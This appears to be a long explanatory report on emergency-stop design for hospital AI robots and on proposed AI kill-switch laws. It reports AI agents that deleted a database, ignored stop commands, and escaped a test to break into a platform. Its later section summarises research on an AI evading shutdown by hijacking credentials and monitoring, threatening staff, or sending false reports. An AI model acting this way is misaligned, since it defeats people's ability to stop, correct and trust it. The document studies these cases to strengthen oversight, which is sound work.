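Backups are the next defence, provided that the login that can delete the original data can't also delete them. If the scheduler sends its backups to a server and can also delete them there, an intruder who controls the scheduler can destroy both the data and the backups. The backup server should instead fetch the data itself, using an account that can only read. It should also prevent anyone from deleting a backup for 30 days after it is made. A different administrator should run the server, with credentials from a separate login system.

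Encrypted backups are useless without their key, so the hospital also needs a spare copy of the key. Storing the spare next to the backup would let one thief take both. Keeping it in a safe avoids this, but the hospital must then remember to destroy that copy when it wants the data erased. A sensible order is to lock the working key on the first day, wait a week, and then have the people who approved the erasure destroy both keys together. This makes old backups unreadable at once, so nobody has to search them for one patient's name.

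### What to save when a system stops

Some evidence disappears when the power goes off, so the hospital has to decide beforehand what to save and in which order. Working memory comes first, because a restart wipes it and it holds the orders the scheduler was preparing and the information it was using. The software that runs the hospital's virtual machines can suspend the scheduler so that its memory doesn't change while it is being copied.

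The logs come next, including the stop command, its number, its sender and each robot's reply. Investigators also need to know exactly which version of the AI model was running. A version name isn't enough, because a supplier may change a file without renaming it. The hospital should save the model file and its settings, or at least a hash, which is a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. To reproduce a decision, investigators also need the input and any random numbers the scheduler used.

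Copying the server's memory must not delay the stop. At half a gigabyte a second, for example, copying 64 gigabytes takes about two minutes, so the robots have to brake or park first.

The snapshot is a new disclosure risk, often a worse one than the database. A database can keep patients' names encrypted on disk, but the scheduler has to decrypt them to use them, so a snapshot of its memory may contain names in plain text, along with passwords and the database key. Someone who steals the snapshot might be able to open the records of patients who had nothing to do with the incident.

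The hospital should encrypt the snapshot with a public key as it is copied. The server that makes the snapshot then can't read the encrypted copy without the private key, which can stay in a safe. After every snapshot, technicians should replace any passwords and keys that were in the memory.

Few people need to read a snapshot. The hospital could name three investigators and require two of them to open it together. The investigators can then give everyone else extracts with the patients' names removed, such as the list of orders from the last ten minutes.

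Each snapshot also needs its own key and a deletion date, perhaps 90 days later. If an investigation is still open, a named person can extend the date and give a reason. The ordinary logs should be in a separate file so that deleting the memory doesn't delete them, because the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep those logs for at least six months.

### One stop from command to sealed snapshot

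At 02:10 one night, Khan notices that the scheduler is sending medicines to the wrong wards. The robots can still navigate, so Khan chooses "Park". An attacker has been waiting for this moment and tries something at every step:

| Time | What happens | What the attacker tries | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | Khan presses "Park" | Sends commands from home with Khan's password | Only the control-room computer has the signing key |
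| 02:10:01 | The computer signs command 812, valid for ten seconds | Changes "all 40 robots" to "robot 1" | The signature no longer matches, so the robots reject the altered message |
| 02:10:02 | The command goes out by radio | Jams the channel | The robots miss their heartbeats and park by themselves |
| 02:11 | The robots report that they have parked | Forges reports from robots that are still moving | Each robot signs its report with its own key |
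| 02:11 | The server suspends the scheduler | Tells a hidden program in the scheduler to wipe the log | A suspended program can't run, and another server already has the log |
| 02:12 | The server copies and encrypts the memory | Steals the copy | The private key is in a safe |
| 02:14 | The storage system seals the snapshot for 90 days | Deletes it with an administrator's login | The storage system refuses any deletion before the date |
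| Next morning | Two investigators open the snapshot | Bribes one of them to look up a neighbour | The other is present, and a log records each search |
| Day 90 | The hospital destroys the snapshot's key | Asked for this on day 3, to hide the cause | Early deletion needs three approvals and a week's wait |

The attacker does better by taking over the control-room computer before 02:10. That computer can sign valid commands, so the attacker can park the fleet at will, or show Khan 40 robots as parked while they are still delivering. The signed reports don't help if the screen doesn't display them accurately. A second display on a separate computer would reveal the deception, as would a phone call to a nurse who can see a robot moving. The nurse can also press the robot's red button, which doesn't depend on the control room.

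Sealing the snapshot proves only that nobody has changed it since 02:14. If the hidden program had been writing false entries in the log for a month, the snapshot and the copy on the other server would both contain those entries. Investigators would have to compare the log with records that the scheduler never controlled, such as the robots' reports and the pharmacy's stock.

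## Testing the stop and recording the exercise

Khan stopped the fleet quickly because he noticed the wrong deliveries at once and knew what to do. On another night the supervisor might be on a break, take the odd deliveries as a sign of a busy shift, or wait for a manager to agree. Signed commands and second channels don't prevent these delays, and the hospital can discover them only by practising the stop. Financial trading has some of the most detailed rules for such practice. It also provides a costly example of what happens without it.

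### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated its losses of 1 August 2012 and set out the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

A few days earlier, a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was filled, and had not retested the function. When customers' orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it kept sending out trades for orders it had already filled. In 45 minutes,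 the server made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

From 8:01, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic alert and lagged when trading was heavy. It also wasn't linked to the orders, so exceeding the limit didn't stop any of them.

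Technicians then looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight had no procedures for such an incident. Asking the technicians in a one-hour exercise when they would disconnect the system would probably have exposed that gap.

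Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million because it didn't finish an exercise properly. In October 2011 it tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and on Monday morning one trading desk was still using the test data to quote prices. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges over the August 2012 losses.

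### What EU trading firms must test

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm in the EU to have a stop, known as "kill functionality", that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client each order came from, so that it can cancel some orders and leave the rest.

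The stop can be a mixture of switches and procedures rather than a single button. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows this, provided that a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight, because its trades had already gone through and its server kept sending new ones. Other parts of the regulation address this by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must also disable itself until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

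The regulation also requires several kinds of test:

- Every year, the firm must check that its systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest volumes of messages and trades from the previous six months. These tests must not affect live trading.
- Every year, it must test its plans for disruption, which include a policy on using the kill function.
- Every year, it must simulate cyber-attacks on its systems.
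- Periodically, it must test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.

None of these duties expressly requires a firm to use the kill function in live trading, or to run an unannounced drill for the person who would have to use it.

A yearly test can also become outdated if the system changes the next day. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises firms to consider retesting after they change the logic of a kill switch, the triggers for alerts or an outside supplier. It adds that a firm should be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent.

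Trading also has a second stop, operated by the trading venue. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to do so itself.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, checked how ten trading firms were applying the rules. All ten had adequate controls on outgoing orders, according to its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). But some had outdated policies or poor records of their tests, and in some cases nobody had written down who was responsible for a control. Ten firms are too few to describe the industry, but a hospital could easily have the same weaknesses.

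### Five tests for the hospital

The invented hospital needs to test the robots, the people and the access list, and no single exercise covers all three.

| Test | What it can reveal | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Component proof test | A stuck contact or a weak brake | Monthly |
| Live stop | Robots that don't receive or obey the fleet command | Every three months, and after any change to the stop path |
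| Unannounced drill | Slow noticing, hesitation, an absent deputy | Monthly, on different shifts |
| Restart drill | Unexpected movement, old orders, long delays | Every six months |
| Refusal test | A command that works for someone with no right to give it | Every three months, and when a holder leaves |

For the proof test, a technician takes the robot out of service and fills its drawers with weights equal to a full load. The robot drives along a marked track towards a soft barrier, the technician presses the red button, and someone measures the stopping distance. If the button has two channels, the technician also opens each one separately, because a robot with one stuck contact still stops normally. After putting everything back in place, the technician presses the button once more to check for wires left disconnected.

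In a live stop, the supervisor sends the real command to working robots. The hospital can start with one robot, then five, and stop the whole fleet only after those tests succeed. It chooses a quiet hour, gives urgent medicines to porters and puts an observer beside each moving robot with a hand near the red button. Robots on their chargers can receive a version of the command marked as a test, which they acknowledge without latching. The mark has to be part of the signed message and apply only to that message, because a robot left in a lasting "test mode" would acknowledge a real stop and keep driving.

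The unannounced drill needs a fault that looks real but can't hurt anyone. The exercise leader could load several robots with dummy packets and send them to the wrong wards, while porters carry the real medicines. The supervisor doesn't know about the drill, but the ward managers do. Everyone in the hospital knows a phrase that means "this is a real emergency" and ends any drill at once. If the supervisor hasn't noticed anything after 20 minutes, the leader ends the exercise and records a failure.

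Attackers can also use drills as an excuse to have real alarms ignored. A caller who tells the control room "it's only an exercise" might delay the response by several minutes. Staff should respond to every alarm as if it were real, and should call the exercise leader back on a known number before accepting that an exercise is over.

In the restart drill, which uses six robots, technicians clear the corridor and check that resetting a robot doesn't make it move, that it fetches new orders, and that it doesn't deliver anything twice. They also time the work, since it's better to learn how long a full restart takes in a drill than after a real stop at the start of the morning round. With ten minutes' observation after each restart, one technician needs 6 hours and 40 minutes for all 40 robots.

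In the refusal test, someone with written permission from the hospital tries things the system should prevent. The tester might use a former employee's login, replay yesterday's stop command, or ask to erase a robot with two approvals instead of three. A command that the system fails to refuse will take effect, so the tester must send each one to a robot where it would do no harm, such as one already standing in the workshop or one with only invented names in its memory. The tester also checks that each refusal raised an alarm, and that someone authorized to give the same command still can.

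Every exercise should end with a search for anything it left behind, including dummy orders, test accounts and disconnected wires. Knight lost $7.5 million because it skipped this search. A second person should repeat the search before normal service resumes.

### Where the time goes

The hospital can't tell what to improve from a total stopping time alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risks, decide and intervene, then watch the effect. For a drill, the hospital can adapt this by separately timing how long staff take to notice the problem, decide to stop the system and give the command, and how long the command takes to work.

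The exercise leader knows when the fault began, and the logs show when the command went out and when each robot stopped. It is harder to establish when the supervisor decided to stop them. An observer can note when the supervisor first mentions a problem, and recorded phone calls help, but someone may also have to ask the supervisor afterwards.

Here are the invented results of a drill that began at 03:00:

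| Part | Ends when | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Khan suspects a fault | 4 min 20 s |
| Deciding | Khan decides to park the fleet | 6 min 30 s |
| Commanding | The command goes out | 25 s |
| Taking effect | The last moving robot stops | 50 s |

Noticing and deciding take up 90 per cent of the total of 12 minutes and 5 seconds. Halving the robots' response time would save only 25 seconds, while halving Khan's decision time would save over three minutes. He spent most of the 6½ minutes phoning wards to confirm that the deliveries were wrong, then trying to reach a manager. The hospital could give him a rule of a kind that Knight's technicians lacked: after two unexplained wrong deliveries within ten minutes, park the fleet first and phone afterwards.

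### What a run of successes proves

If a stop fails with probability p and the drills are independent, the chance that n drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n drills have succeeded, engineers commonly set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p. They can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below that value.

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Time needed at one drill a month |
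|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 59 | 5% | Almost 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 25 years |

Like the 12 trials of the humanoid robot, a year of monthly drills without a failure can't rule out a stop that fails one time in five. One failure in the 12 drills would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to 34 per cent, and the hospital would need 93 drills in total, with no more than one failure, to bring it below 5 per cent.

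The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real emergencies. Twelve successful drills on Tuesday mornings show little about whether the stop would work on a Sunday night. If technicians replace the stop software after the tenth drill, the first ten results apply only to the old software.

Parts are much easier than people to test in large numbers. If technicians press all 40 red buttons every month, they will have 320 results after eight months. If none fails and the buttons are alike, that is enough to conclude that the buttons' failure rate is below 1 per cent, but the tests don't measure whether Khan would notice a fault.

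Monthly drills are still worth running because they find common faults well. A fault that blocks one stop in five has a 93 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 12 drills. A fault that blocks one stop in 100 has only an 11 per cent chance, so the hospital has to look for rare faults by other means, such as tracing each part of the stop path.

Even 299 successful refusal tests prove little, because an attacker doesn't choose a method at random. A system that rejects the same cancelled card 299 times may still accept a replayed message. Testers should spend their time trying new methods of attack rather than repeating old ones.

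### How often to test the parts

This table shows how more frequent proof tests would improve the one-channel red button, again assuming two dangerous faults per million hours and a ten-year life:

| Time between tests | Chance of failure when needed, if tests find every fault | If tests find 90% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.88% | 1.7% |
| Three months | 0.22% | 1.1% |
| One month | 0.07% | 0.94% |
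| One week | 0.02% | 0.89% |

With perfect tests, testing the button monthly instead of yearly cuts its failure rate to a twelfth. If the tests miss a tenth of the faults, the same change cuts the failure rate by less than half, and weekly tests add almost nothing. A hospital that already tests monthly would do better to improve the test, for example by using full drawers.

Testing can also create risk. If technicians disconnect the button for ten minutes during each test and the robot keeps working, it has no red button for that time. With weekly tests, this adds 0.1 per cent to the chance of failure, about six times as much as the hidden faults that remain. If τ is the time without a button, λ the fault rate and T the interval between tests, the total λT/2 + τ/T is smallest when

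T = √(2τ/λ)

which in this case is about 17 days. As with repairs, keeping the robot in the workshop avoids the extra risk, and the hospital can then test as often as its technicians have time.

### Whether people intervene in time

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, a term they use to include chatbots. In 60 incidents, people could see the failure but had no real opportunity to stop it before it took effect. The agent was working largely on its own in 54 of those. In 42 incidents, some of which may be among the 60, someone tried to stop the system or hand control to a person, and the attempt failed.

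One coding agent deleted the main database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Practice wouldn't make a supervisor fast enough to prevent that, so the protection has to come from limiting what the agent is allowed to delete. Drills would have been more useful to a director at Meta who watched an agent delete her emails. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept going until she ended the program on her computer. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. A trial with a few worthless emails might have shown her that the phone command didn't work.

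As with other publicised incidents, these numbers don't show how often human intervention fails in general.

People can fail to notice warnings even when they are frequent. Wang and colleagues cite the fatal crash of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his last trip. In that time, his hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

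### Whether people intervene correctly

An override can also fail because the person believes the system's output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

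| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI was simulated and its errors were deliberately made unusually concentrated, so the percentages don't predict what happens in a clinic. But they show that a qualified person with full power to override may not do so.

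*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites supporting evidence from a simulated diagnosis study, in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. It also reports that explanations of the AI's reasoning don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often stopped overseeing it without realising. Supervisors may not notice their own lapses either, so a questionnaire asking whether they stay alert can't replace drills. The paper's main experiment had 36 participants work with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no outward sign. A hospital's drills need the same variety, because if every exercise begins with a flashing alarm, staff get no practice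 at spotting a delivery that merely looks odd.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments and detected 12, 12 and 26 per cent of the agents' errors. Agents often found faults in code and logs, while the person often noticed when a result made no scientific sense. The person was therefore still needed, but the low detection rates are a reason not to rely on one human as the only check.

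*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74 per cent depended mainly on human evaluation. In 68 per cent, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short runs give people more chances to catch mistakes, but they also give them more to review.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) restates an old finding, the irony of automation, that the more capable a system is, the harder it is for people to intervene reliably. It suggests making users think before they accept an answer. For example, the hospital's scheduler could hide its proposed order of deliveries until the pharmacist has chosen the first delivery. It also suggests letting software check whatever needs no judgement, such as whether the ward on the label matches the patient's ward.

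### Testing people instead of ticking boxes

An inspector could easily miss all these weaknesses. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether an organisation meets the EU AI Act's oversight rules. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that a stop button exists and that the overseers have had training and been told that people tend to trust AI too much. This is cheap, but a hospital could pass even if nobody there would press the button in time.

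They also doubt that a checklist could ever be complete, because there would always be more details to specify, such as the overseer's skills or the length of a shift. Without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

The alternative is to have overseers monitor a system for a set period and measure whether they detect its errors, intervene when necessary and choose correctly which decisions to override. This requires time and people trained in such studies. The results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test when software or staff change. Langer and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. Their position paper does not test either method.

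Knight's experience supports their doubts. Its compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied with the rule. According to the SEC, the staff didn't consider what would happen if the server software malfunctioned.

AESIA proposes testing judgement with a "forced error" mode. The supplier builds in a mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer records how its staff respond. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real mistake. The hospital could give its pharmacists 40 delivery lists from a copy of the scheduler, with errors in six. It should count both the wrong lists they approve and the correct ones they reject, because someone who rejects every list will catch all the errors but be no use as an overseer.

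### A completed exercise record

After each exercise, the hospital writes down what happened while people still remember it. This is the invented record of Khan's drill:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exercise | No. 31, unannounced drill, 17 November 2026, 03:00 to 05:00 |
| Scenario | Six robots carry dummy packets to the wrong wards |
| Participants | Khan, night supervisor (not told beforehand); Adler, technician; Moreau, exercise leader; six observers |
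| Safeguards | Porters carry all medicines; one observer beside each moving robot |
| Commands | 03:11:15, "Park", no. 655, by Khan; 03:12:05, red button on robot 23, by an observer; 03:40, "Park", no. 656, by Khan |
| Times | Noticing 4:20; deciding 6:30; commanding 0:25; taking effect 0:50 |
| Result | First command: five of six moving robots parked, and all 34 on chargers acknowledged. Second command, to robot 23 after repair: obeyed |
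| Restart | Adler restarted six robots in 61 minutes, with no unexpected movement |
| Clean-up | Moreau deleted the dummy orders; Adler checked at 04:58 |

The failures have their own table, so that each one has an owner and a date:

| Failure | Repair | Owner | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 23's clock was 14 seconds fast, so it rejected the command as expired | Clock corrected | Adler | 17 November, passed |
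| The clock alarm went to a mailbox that nobody reads at night | Alarm moved to the control-room screen | Novak | 24 November, passed |
| Khan had no rule for when to park the fleet | Written rule and training | Ruiz | 15 December |
| Haas, the network contractor, didn't answer the phone | Night number for Haas and Peeters | Sato | 10 December |

The owner must make sure the repair happens, even if someone else does the work. A repair is finished only when the retest succeeds. The hospital then updates the access list, giving Khan's entry a new "last test" date and leaving Haas's as "Never".

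An investigator can use the command numbers to compare the record with the robots' own logs. EU trading firms must record when a software change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was. The hospital can record the same details for each repair, which will help if the next drill goes wrong for a new reason.

### Making the record tamper-evident

Someone may later want to change a record, perhaps to hide that a fault was known before an accident. The hospital can make such changes detectable by including in each record the hash of the previous record. If anyone alters record 31, its hash will no longer match the hash stored in record 32.

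A person who controls the whole file could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, so the newest hash also has to be kept somewhere that person can't reach. Moreau could send it to an outside auditor after each exercise, or the hospital's board could print it in its minutes. Corrections go into a new entry that refers to the old one, which stays unchanged.

The hash chain can't reveal an exercise that nobody recorded. If the hospital ran 20 drills and kept only the 12 successes, the chain would still be intact, but the statistics would be worthless. Moreau should register each exercise's number and date with the auditor before it begins, so that a missing record leaves a gap that someone has to explain. A false entry written on the night of the exercise would also pass the hash check, so the record also needs the robots' signed reports and the observers' own signatures.

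### What an attacker could learn

The full record would help an intruder plan an attack. It shows that Khan needs almost 11 minutes to notice a fault and decide to stop the fleet, that a wrong clock can make a robot ignore a stop, and that nobody answers the contractor's phone at 03:00. The access list also identifies the people whose credentials an intruder would want to steal, their deputies, and the five people who can approve an erasure.

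The hospital should therefore let only a few people read the full versions, and log who does. The paper copy in the control room should list only the names and phone numbers needed for stopping and restarting, not the people who approve erasures. The robots' supplier needs the details of the clock fault but not the staff's names.

For patients, other staff and other hospitals, Moreau can write a shareable version:

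| Full record | Shareable version |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2026, 03:00 | A night in November |
| Khan, Adler, Moreau | A supervisor, a technician and an exercise leader |
| Noticing 4:20, deciding 6:30 | People took most of the stopping time |
| Robot 23's clock was 14 seconds fast | One of six moving robots ignored the command; repaired and retested |
| Haas didn't answer the phone | One weakness still open, with a deadline for its repair |

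The hospital might leave out anything embarrassing and claim that it must stay secret. To prevent this, the shareable version should always give the number of exercises, failures and overdue repairs, since these counts are of little use to an attacker. It should also describe each weakness once the repair has passed its retest.

The shareable version can also include a hash of the full record, so that an inspector who later sees the full record can check that it is the original. Because names and times are easy to guess, an attacker could try likely versions of the record until one produced the published hash. Adding a long random number to the full record before calculating the hash makes this guessing infeasible.

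## Whether a government or manufacturer should hold a stop control

Nearly everyone on the hospital's access list works in the building, but the robots' supplier and a regulator might also want a place on it. The supplier may discover a dangerous fault in every robot it has sold, and the regulator may decide that the hospital is running a dangerous system and won't stop it.

### Ordering a stop and holding the switch

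A regulator that can only order a stop depends on the hospital to carry it out. Khan receives the order, checks that it is genuine, asks porters to take the urgent medicines and presses "Park". But Khan may not answer the phone, the managers may refuse, or an intruder may control the computer that sends the command.

If the regulator holds its own switch, none of these people can block the stop, but they can't correct it either. An official in another city who doesn't know that the robots' navigation is faulty might order the fleet to park when it should halt where it is.

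An outsider can also stop a system by withholding its permission to run. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should need a valid licence to work. Slashdot describes a scheme in which the chip maker administers the licences and a regulator periodically renews them. A chip stops or slows down when its licence expires. The scheduler's five-minute login works the same way.

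If chip licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are spread evenly, the average chip will run for another 15 days after a regulator stops renewing them. One-hour licences would cut that average to 30 minutes, but a one-hour fault in the renewal service could then stop every chip.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the government order a stop and the company carry it out. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would cover AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to any company that offers such a system to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions every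 year.

The department would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop the model's inference, so that it produces no more output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

While writing the rules, the department must also consider requiring milder measures, such as having a company slow the model down, disable one capability, or move whatever depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. These measures resemble the partial stops for the hospital's scheduler. The department doesn't have to include any of them in the final rules. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

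The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, but would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the national intelligence director. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The others are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, the AI hiding from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control, meaning the AI pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

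The order must be proportionate. The company must then preserve the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its telemetry (the records of its operation), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department checks this by an audit or inspection and reports to Congress. Preserving the weights makes the stop reversible and keeps evidence, which is also why a robot's stop button shouldn't wipe its memory. But the bill doesn't limit how long the company keeps the telemetry or who may read it, and telemetry can include what users typed.

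A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company could therefore wait a week for its first answer. It can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no procedure for lifting one after the danger has passed.

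Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That is about 15 times the daily revenue from the model for a company that only just qualifies, with $500 million a year from it. For a company that earns $50 billion a year from the model, the maximum fine is about 15 per cent of daily revenue, so paying it would cost less than switching the model off. The department could then ask the Attorney General to go to court, which takes time.

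### What the bill leaves unsecured

The bill doesn't require companies to secure the shutdown capability against misuse. A company wouldn't have to limit which employees can use it, require a second approval or record who gave the command. The nearest provisions are the duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and the department's duty to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days. Those standards could cover security, but companies could ignore them. The bill also exempts nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests. This would keep a description of the switch from the public, but someone who broke into the department's files could still read it.

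The definition of a covered incident has a similar gap. It covers blocking a lawful shutdown, which the company must report within 15 days. It apparently doesn't cover using a stolen password to shut down a healthy system, because nobody has interfered with a shutdown and the AI hasn't misbehaved. The EU's Machinery Regulation has much the same gap.

Companies would also have to work out for themselves how to recognise a genuine order. An attacker could phone a company's night shift, claim to speak for the Secretary and mention the $20 million a day to hurry the staff. So a government power to order stops can lead to an unauthorised stop even if the government holds no switch.

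The bill also doesn't expressly require companies to test the capability. A technical defect doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company might therefore learn that its switch is broken only when it receives an order, and still avoid a fine by repairing it in that time.

In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors present their bill as a response to two recent incidents, but it fits neither well. In one, an agent built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released. Lawyers could argue over whether the escape took the agent "outside"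 the test.

The other incident is the Commerce Department's order in June that led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models worldwide. Lieu's office says the department issued the order because of the models' advanced hacking capabilities. A dangerous capability is not itself a covered incident, so the Secretary could not have issued an emergency order under the bill on that ground alone.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he would have to reintroduce it, but by then he will be one of the House Democrats' leaders.

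### The Senate bill and California's plans

Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch and make the developer responsible for using it. Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill on 16 September 2026, but this required every senator's consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay. Paul's objection blocked only the fast track. A day earlier, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) had reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on this or two other AI bills.

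California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 18 September, asks for recommendations on several changes to the state's AI laws. One change would require a kill switch for the most advanced models and have an independent organisation continually verify that it works. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of four outside experts who advised the state, listed "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

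Continual verification would expose a broken switch sooner than the federal bill would, but the order covers only the switch's "efficacy". An inspector could confirm that a model stops within seconds without checking whether a dismissed employee can still stop it. Inspections also won't start soon, because the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving the organisations that would do them.

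The recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) says the shutdown power would cover systems that officials "deem dangerous". The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and how much power officials get depends on how it defines an emergency.

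Congress could also overrule parts of California's plan. As introduced, a rival federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including outside audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors published a summary of a version that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reports that the text of that version hadn't been released.

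| Proposal or power | Who decides to stop | Who carries it out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security, or the company | The company | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company | Fast track blocked in September |
| California's recommendations | State officials, or the company | The company | Not yet law |
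| Export controls | Commerce Department | The company | Used in June 2026 |

None of these measures gives a government its own switch. The American government can already cause a shutdown without the new bills, as the Commerce Department's use of export law showed in June. Alan Rozenshtein objects, according to Small Wars Journal's summary, that this power is enormous but has no coherent legal framework for when and by what standard to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act would supply some rules, but the export power would remain.

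### The case for outside control

Supporters of outside control doubt that a company will always stop its own system in time. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a company could fail to do so. The developer may be unwilling to stop it for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the AI is acting autonomously. The AI may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control.

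These failures are not independent. An AI system acting to avoid shutdown could persuade or threaten the people who would stop it, or send them false reports so that they see nothing wrong. A second person inside the company adds little protection if they rely on the same false reports as the first.

In *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, the advocacy group ControlAI wants governments to have their own kill switches so that a regulator can stop several companies at once. It stresses that a company that notices a serious problem in another's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them. The group also raises the possibility of an international kill switch.

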